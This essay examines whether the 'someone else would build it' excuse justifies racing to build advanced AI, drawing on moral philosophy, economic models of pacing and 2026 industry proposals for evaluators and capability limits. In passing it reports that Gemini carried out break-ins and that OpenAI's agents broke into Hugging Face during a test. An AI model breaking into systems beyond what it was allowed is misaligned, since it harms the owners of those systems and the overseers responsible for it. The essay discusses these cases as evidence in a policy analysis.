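Glover also considered the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit had done a hundredth of the total harm. This reasoning applies where harm comes in degrees, as it does if each researcher who works on AI makes it arrive a little sooner.

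### Your work minus your replacement's

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates the consequentialist defence with numbers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful work. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company probably adds little to its emissions, because someone else would have done the job, and she can give much of her salary to good causes. MacAskill doesn't extend this argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man.

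Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that filling one job starts a chain, because the new recruit leaves another post, which somebody else then fills. If a researcher leaves OpenAI and OpenAI replaces her with someone from Google, Google has a vacancy. The effect of her departure depends on where the chain ends. It might end with a newcomer to the field, or with a team that works one person short because nobody good enough is available.

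### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams gave the best-known objection in his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist who is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster.

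MacAskill's subtraction implies that George should take the job, since he would feed his family and slow the weapons down. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. If George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, then other people's plans determine what he ought to do. He would have a duty to do weapons research just because a keener chemist would otherwise do it. Williams thought that expecting George to put aside a conviction he has built his life around, whenever the calculation favors it, was an attack on his integrity.

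He did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting foreigner, will shoot one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. An AI developer who believes that taking part makes human extinction less likely could claim to be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a developer is guessing what its rivals will do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, while most of the people a developer puts at risk have not been asked.

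Glover suspected that people who appeal to integrity sometimes protect their own moral purity while others suffer for it. He also thought we can admire someone for being unable to do a terrible thing and still think the refusal was a mistake. This reply is fair in Jim's case but weaker in George's, because George's refusal would harm others much less, unless the rival's zeal leads to a far worse weapon.

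Complicity, or sharing in a wrong by helping with it, is a related worry. A getaway driver shares the blame for a bank robbery even if the robbers could easily have hired someone else. Politicians use a similar excuse when they defend selling weapons to oppressive governments by saying that the victims would be no better off without the sale. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks it often fails to justify the sales. But complicity requires a wrong, and while everyone agrees that robbing banks is wrong, many AI developers believe that what they are building will do great good.

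Williams also wrote that the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim's refusal gave him no other option, as most people are when they make such a claim. Jim's refusal doesn't force anyone to shoot. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had "no choice" about releasing its chatbot after OpenAI gave its technology to Microsoft. Google had a strong commercial reason to release it, but it could have accepted a smaller share of the search market. In September 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes wrote that competition explains why it is hard for AI companies to slow down but doesn't relieve them of responsibility for carrying on.

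### Replaceable to what degree?

The claim that someone else will build it is usually too strong. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recommends replacing "will" with "might", and adds that a replacement may be hard to find, take a long time to start or do the work worse. It also says the claim is logically the same as predicting that you will do the job if everyone else refuses, which sounds much less like an excuse.

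The time it takes to replace someone who holds back varies widely. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's break with it, and two graduates copied GPT-2 in about six months. York thought the first full hydrogen bomb test would have come almost three years later if the United States had held back. A commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion on LessWrong, wrote that Hinton is one of the few people who can't say somebody else would have done it. This may be too harsh, since others would probably have made neural networks work eventually, though perhaps years later.

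An invented example shows what a delay might be worth. Suppose a leading AI developer closes down, which delays a dangerous capability by three months. The capability has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each extra month of preparation lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Once it arrives, it also saves 30 million lives a year, the same generous assumption as in the earlier calculation about delay.

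| Effect of closing down | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| **Three more months to prepare** | 24 million saved |
| **Benefits arrive three months later** | 7.5 million lost |
| **Each 0.1 points of risk that its safety work would have removed** | 8 million lost |

Without the last row, closing saves 16.5 million lives on average, even though somebody else builds the same system. But closing also ends the developer's safety work. If that work would have lowered the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, a fiftieth of the total risk, closing does more harm than good.

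The answer depends on where the staff and equipment would go if the developer closed. If half of the safety work continued at other organisations, the developer's work would have to be worth twice as much to justify staying open. If rivals hired its other researchers and took over its chips, the delay might shrink to one month, and the threshold would fall to about 0.07 points. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company. A developer that relies on the replaceability argument should at least say how long it thinks its absence would delay the field and how much its safety work achieves.

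On the same numbers, one researcher's share can matter. If the three-month delay required 1,000 researchers to leave the field for good, each departure would delay the capability by only a little over two hours. But by Glover's reasoning about the beans, each would also account for 16,500 of the lives saved, before subtracting any lost safety work.

### An excuse that makes itself true

Suppose three developers would each stop if they expected the other two to stop. Each predicts that the others will build, and so builds too. The predictions come true only because all three developers acted on them. Afterwards, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little, though together they caused the whole result.

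*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, similarly argues that if even one company builds an ethically dubious model, the others are at a disadvantage unless they consider doing the same. Glover called such self-reinforcing effects spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. A chief executive who announces that AI is coming regardless gives rivals another reason to expect no restraint.

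OpenAI's history fits this pattern. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman used the excuse to argue for getting ahead of Google. Seven years later, ChatGPT led Google to speed up its own releases. Altman may have been right that someone else would build it anyway, but OpenAI helped make that happen sooner.

The prediction isn't always self-fulfilling. If Sakharov was right, the Soviet Union would have built the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did. A developer who uses the excuse therefore needs evidence that its rivals would continue if it stopped, and evidence that they are building now isn't enough.

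The excuse also becomes more dangerous as more people accept it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, describes the worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by falsely claiming that their actions make no difference. Glover was willing to accept that a principle could be correct and still best kept quiet, but AI executives have made this argument well known.

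### Leading in order to raise standards

Amodei's defence of Anthropic is more ambitious. He claims that a careful developer at the frontier does good because it can raise standards at every other company. He calls this a "race to the top", and insists that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

This also addresses a weakness in the comparison with George. George keeps the keener chemist out by taking the laboratory's only job, but OpenAI and Google still train their models when Anthropic trains one. Anthropic may take some customers, investors and staff from them, but most of the good it does for safety elsewhere has to come from influence.

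Amodei describes several ways this influence could work. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract good researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, so that those companies take an interest in it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and detailed public accounts of the risks can help society oversee the industry.

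He admits that this plan has a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company can still push others to improve without being in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for leading. If a company in second place would have most of the same influence, Anthropic needs to show that the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed.

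### The record so far

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of copying. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for them. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the international AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one ready by the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit.

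The timing suggests that the later companies responded at least as much to the deadline as to Anthropic's example. Anthropic still deserves some credit for showing governments that a company could write such a policy and keep selling its products. The evaluator METR had also proposed the idea.

Companies can also follow each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Having a safety framework doesn't guarantee careful conduct, since Meta and xAI both had one by the time the Future of Life Institute gave them a D.

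Published methods have spread further, but a safety method that works can also speed up the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, and every major developer now uses some version of it. It made models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, starting with ChatGPT.

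The newest test of the race to the top is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals, and it has since begun working with them. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. If OpenAI gives its evaluators equal access and lets them publish their findings, this will be better evidence for the race to the top than the frameworks were, because a company gives up more by letting outsiders in than by publishing a policy.

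These gains must be weighed against the number of new competitors founded by people worried about AI. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said a year later that AI was his number one risk for the century. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI partly out of concern about Google, which had bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI, saying it would build a safer kind of AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

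Each of these companies was a new competitor, but some added more competitive pressure than others. Safe Superintelligence said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, so at first it took few customers from anyone. And some of the founders would otherwise have done similar work at Google. But a founder's concern about safety is a poor predictor of how the company will behave, as xAI's grade shows. Whether the extra companies made the race more dangerous depends partly on which model of competition is right, since Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's differ on the effect of adding rivals.

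### What airlines do differently

Commercial aviation is much safer than it was fifty years ago, although airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely. Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how the industry was adopting AI, and his preliminary findings pointed to a gentle race to the top on safety, according to Gupta's (2020) summary. The industry was trying AI on tasks where mistakes would matter less, such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance, before trusting it to control a plane.

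However, airlines became safer by relying on cooperation and a regulator instead of competing on safety. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), a group that included American airlines, the aviation regulator and NASA decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. Airlines share data on hazards so that everyone can correct a problem before it causes a crash, and no airline advertises that it is safer than the others. Amodei, by contrast, wants recruits and customers to reward the safest company.

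Boeing's 737 MAX shows that competition can still defeat such arrangements. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes the next summer. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but chose to put larger engines on the 737, which was quicker. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It left the software out of the pilots' manual and persuaded the regulator not to require simulator training, a requirement that would have made the plane less attractive to airlines.

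Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020, a US House committee concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed. Boeing had to answer to a regulator, and its customers cared a lot about crashes, but it still compromised safety where neither could easily see. AI companies have more room to do this because most frontier models don't need a regulator's approval, and some failures stay hidden for months, as Gemini's break-ins did.

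### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety standards, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. This might be worthwhile if the standards were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's are still "woefully inadequate". A rival that copied all of them would then be building something dangerous, and doing so sooner because of Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic could have been in second place and still encouraged others to raise their standards.

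Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway, and a misunderstanding that makes companies more careful is a weak objection.

The main reply comes from the essay Mowshowitz was criticising, in which Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and that carefully built AI is one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. Several companies can already build powerful systems, so if Anthropic withdrew, the others would set the standards. He also notes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead. The six-week delay is now another example.

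This is a reasonable answer if today's best practices come close to making AI safe, because spreading them would remove most of the danger. If they fall far short, as Mowshowitz believes, the time everyone loses because of Anthropic matters more than the practices it spreads. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders could trust this more if he named the evidence that would change his mind. Globes similarly wrote in September that nobody could judge how much weight companies gave to safety until they specified which test results would make them delay a product.

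## Under what conditions would rivals slow down together?

Most of the companies that held back in 2026 acted alone, and several of their leaders said they would go further if their rivals did the same. Two economic models from that autumn help explain when rivals could slow down together and what might prevent it.

### Two firms that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Their model works as follows:

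- Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is all the progress it has made so far.
- A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time.
- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.
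- Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

In this model, pacing means letting capability rise exactly as fast as the threshold. Two firms that do this run no risk, but their profits grow more slowly than if they raced. The firms can respond to each other at any time, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which choose their level of safety once.

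Whether the firms race or pace depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety advances at half of full speed. Racing instead of pacing adds 10 percentage points to a firm's yearly profit growth, and its rival's racing subtracts 6, so if both race, their profits grow only 4 points faster than if both paced. For simplicity, suppose also that the yearly risk is the same however far above the threshold they are.

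| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 4%** | Race | The extra growth is worth more than the risk, even when both race |
| **4% to 10%** | Race or pace, depending on what each expects | Both prefer pacing, but slowing down against a rival that always races costs 10 points of growth to avoid a smaller risk |
| **Above 10%** | Pace, if they start close enough to the threshold | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will |

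The middle row is an assurance game, so neither firm can bring about the better outcome by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up is about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough for a firm that cares only about profit to refuse to slow down.

In the last row, the leader can protect itself because its own capability determines the danger until the rival catches up. But the leader may prefer to race on even when the risk is high. If it is already far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait in which its profits stop growing and its existing systems remain dangerous. Firms that wait until the danger is obvious may therefore find it harder to slow down than firms that start early.

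Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. In the example, if safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 4% to 2% and from 10% to 5%.

Ethical concern has a similar effect. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. In the example, two firms facing a 3% risk would race if they cared only about profit, but they could pace if they cared enough about other people's losses to treat the risk as twice as bad. So in this model, ethical concern can still matter under competition, though one firm's concern may not be enough.

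Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how great the risk is and where the threshold lies, but real developers disagree about both. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A rival that thinks the danger is slight falls in the first row of the table and would race even if it trusted Amodei completely. Better evidence of danger could therefore help a joint slowdown as much as better relations between the companies.

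### Why secrecy makes it harder

In another version of the model, a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race for the whole delay before its rival reacts. If a firm developing safely moves at half of full speed, six months of secret racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never catches up.

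Slowing down together fails at low risk, even without secrecy. At high risk, it can survive any delay in detecting that a rival has sped up. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and the longest delay it can survive rises from zero as the risk increases.

A company may therefore have a selfish reason to let outsiders see its unreleased systems, because a rival that can check on it has less reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, the outside experts Anthropic has begun to admit, could serve this purpose. But rivals would have to learn what the evaluators find, so the evaluators couldn't report only to the company they are evaluating.

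### A common rule for three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much a common rule would slow a set of labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research, which always gets 5%. Labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

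Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn, so a month's delay can reduce the danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces *H* by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. The first term is then 0.0075, which is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, which reflects the fear of losing the prize, is 0.075. Adding the two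 terms, the month must reduce *H* by about 0.083.

A common rule changes this calculation. If all three labs slow down equally, one of them still wins the prize, and together they bear all the danger. They gain from another month's delay if it reduces *H* by just 0.0025. The results are very different:

| | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 18 months | 75% |
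| **One lab adopts the common rule's pace alone** | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| **A common rule that may add at most 12 months** | 30 months | 47% |
| **A common rule with no such limit** | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and derived the other figures from these two and further assumptions, so none of them is a forecast. He also set *κ*, which determines the strength of the contest for the prize, so that the labs would devote half of their computing power to capability research, as he assumed racing labs would. The model therefore cannot show that the contest causes labs to race. With a contest half as strong, the same labs would take 29 months and face a 49% risk. Nobody has measured how strong the contest is among real companies.

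The model is better evidence for a conditional claim. If labs race this fast although delay would greatly reduce a shared danger, impatience and indifference to the harm they impose on one another are not enough to explain it. Even that depends on the size of the danger. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. (Both figures are averages, since the contest's share depends on whether one removes it from the model before or after the other cause.)

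The second row of the table shows what happens when one lab holds back alone. If it slows almost to a stop, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each lab contributes equally to the danger.

Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals can sometimes hold one another to such a pace without a law. Their results differ largely because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate when a rival speeds up. Which model fits AI better depends on how quickly companies can detect and respond to one another's moves.

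Gan also describes an alternative to a shared rule, in which every lab publishes its capabilities research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's work would make all the labs' systems more dangerous, so each would have reason to slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep a lot to themselves, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A company that relies on secret methods for its revenue would also give up a lot by agreeing.

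### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. They were asking for a way to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which makes sense if companies can't yet check on one another.

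In September, Amodei's first essay on pacing proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and that companies should not wait for legislation before strengthening their safeguards (Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*).

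On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports.

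The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model. Audits might still make companies put more effort into safety. If every lab in the model raised its safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

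This is a fair criticism of the accord as a way to slow down, but less so of audits in general. Gan's model doesn't measure how well auditors catch dangerous systems. Audits could also reduce the secrecy that undermines pacing if the companies shared the results, though the accord doesn't require them to publish anything.

### Limits based on capability

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not go past them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea.

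Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to guessing between two equally likely options, and a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main test data. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7.

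According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems after the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76 on this metric. Pachocki expects more such leaps between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and he said OpenAI might not be testing for them (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). That uncertainty is a reason to base limits on a general measure as well as on tests for known dangers. But the earlier leaps weren't obvious in advance, so developers couldn't use the measure to predict how much danger to expect at a given score.

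Eight days later, Amodei set out five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (roughly, "Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
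- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") points out that their post does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

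| | Would it limit speed? | Would it bind every frontier company? | Who would check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter, July** | Not directly | No | The proposed tools would help |
| **Amodei's essay, September** | Yes, by an unspecified method | Left to governments and industry | Embedded evaluators |
| **White House Accord, September** | No | No | Auditors chosen for each company |
| **Pachocki, 22 November** | Yes, at agreed thresholds | Only if all of them agreed | Not specified |
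| **Amodei, 30 November** | Yes, by waiting periods and thresholds | Yes, by law in the United States | A government agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| **Altman and Brockman, 30 November** | Yes, at agreed thresholds | Not specified | Not specified |

Thresholds and waiting periods would affect competitors differently. The leading company reaches a threshold first and has to stop there while the others catch up. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does the same when it paces. A waiting period slows every company that uses its newest model for research, so it is more likely to preserve their order. A company that is behind should therefore prefer thresholds, while the leader should prefer waiting periods if it cares only about its position.

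### Would it be legal?

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like one. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Congress was considering a bill that would give companies clearer protection when they work together on safety and security.

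Antitrust law already leaves some room for rivals to coordinate. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of forbidding them outright. He thinks limits on the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim exempting such limits would be harmless.

A law that set the limits would largely avoid the problem with competition law, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than striking a deal with one another. Competition law also does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, so legal uncertainty may explain why companies have not signed a joint agreement, but it is a poor explanation for why any one company moves as fast as it does.

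### Would it protect the companies already ahead?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei's essay has pages on making AI trustworthy but none on the officials who could shut it down.

Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, so most start-ups would not have to pay for audits. The exemption doesn't fully answer Le Pogam's objection, since a start-up that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to meet standards its established rivals had helped design. Capability thresholds would at least let the start-up catch up with those rivals before it had to stop.

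His point about regulators is harder to dismiss, because an agency that can block training runs could favour particular companies or punish a president's critics. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. That would help, but the agency would still have to judge risks that experts cannot yet measure well. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, but he would still rather give a government this power than leave companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

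### Could anyone check?

Perplexity would be a convenient basis for an agreement because it is a single number, but companies can't yet compare their numbers. Developers use different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Models can also become more capable without any change in perplexity, for example through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. A company could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still race to build more capable models.

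Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses and proposes using other measurements too. Embedded evaluators could fix some of them by testing every company's models on the same private text, but they would have more trouble judging whether a company had met the safety conditions for going further. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. His proposal doesn't specify how to measure that milestone or who would verify it, according to Reuters' reporting in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

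The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei prefers thresholds tied to safety, which would let companies advance as soon as they could show that it was safe. His approach is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, but it works only if people can tell where the safety threshold is. A cap on computing power is cruder but needs no such judgement, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure safety, which is a considerable advantage while the science of testing is this weak.

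### Is a slowdown in one country long enough?

Chinese officials and state media have not treated the proposals as an offer of joint restraint. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China has also voiced concern that American companies are coordinating to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

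The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with export controls that keep advanced chips from China. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and the follower is free to catch up. A Chinese government that expects to stay behind has less to gain from agreeing to slow down. Amodei wants the controls because a larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful if China won't agree. Export controls therefore make a slowdown in the United States alone safer, but they may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. The new US-China dialogue has not yet produced any limit on the speed of development.

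Lifland thinks safety needs far more time than any American lead allows, and objects that Amodei seems to think the risks can become very small without much international coordination. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that can add at most 12 months of delay reduces the risk from 75% to 47%, while a rule with no limit reduces it to 6%. A year's delay would be well worth having in that scenario, but most of the danger would remain. Gan took his main inputs from Lifland's organisation, so his scenario isn't independent support for Lifland's view.

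Other critics reject pacing altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). The Observer column argues nearly the opposite, that companies should develop AI as fast as before but test it more thoroughly before release, as drug companies do with new medicines. Such testing might address the danger that comes from customers, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

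### What support for binding rules reveals

A company might ask for limits on everyone because it fears the technology and would slow down if its rivals did. The leaders say this is their position, and it fits the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's table. But the firms in that row care only about profit and want to slow down because a disaster would end their earnings, so even sincere support for a joint slowdown doesn't prove ethical concern.

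In September, when Trump was dismissing calls for a slowdown, a chief executive could also ask for strict rules without much risk of getting them. The proposals of late November are somewhat more convincing because they came after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which made legislation more likely. But a company that expects a law has an interest in proposing its own version first.

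The details of a company's proposal for regulation are more informative than the fact that it made one. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. A company seeking protection from regulation would probably want a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training runs at his own company, Anthropic. Amodei's requests fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic only wants to reduce its legal burdens, but they don't rule out a commercial motive, since strict rules could hurt its competitors more.

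OpenAI's position is less clear. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose ground, which is how a player in an assurance game reasons. But its proposal commits it to little until somebody sets the limits and gains the power to enforce them. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

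Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research, but it asks Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that following the 14-day rule throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. If Anthropic is sincere, the fear of losing ground to rivals explains much of the difference between the two waits, which would support the weak claim.

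A proposed limit would be better evidence of a company's sincerity if it would soon affect that company. If OpenAI proposed that nobody go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 until monitoring improves, it would be offering to stop just as it expects its models to gain major new abilities, whereas a limit of 0.50 might not affect it for years. Neither Pachocki nor Amodei has named a value for the first threshold.
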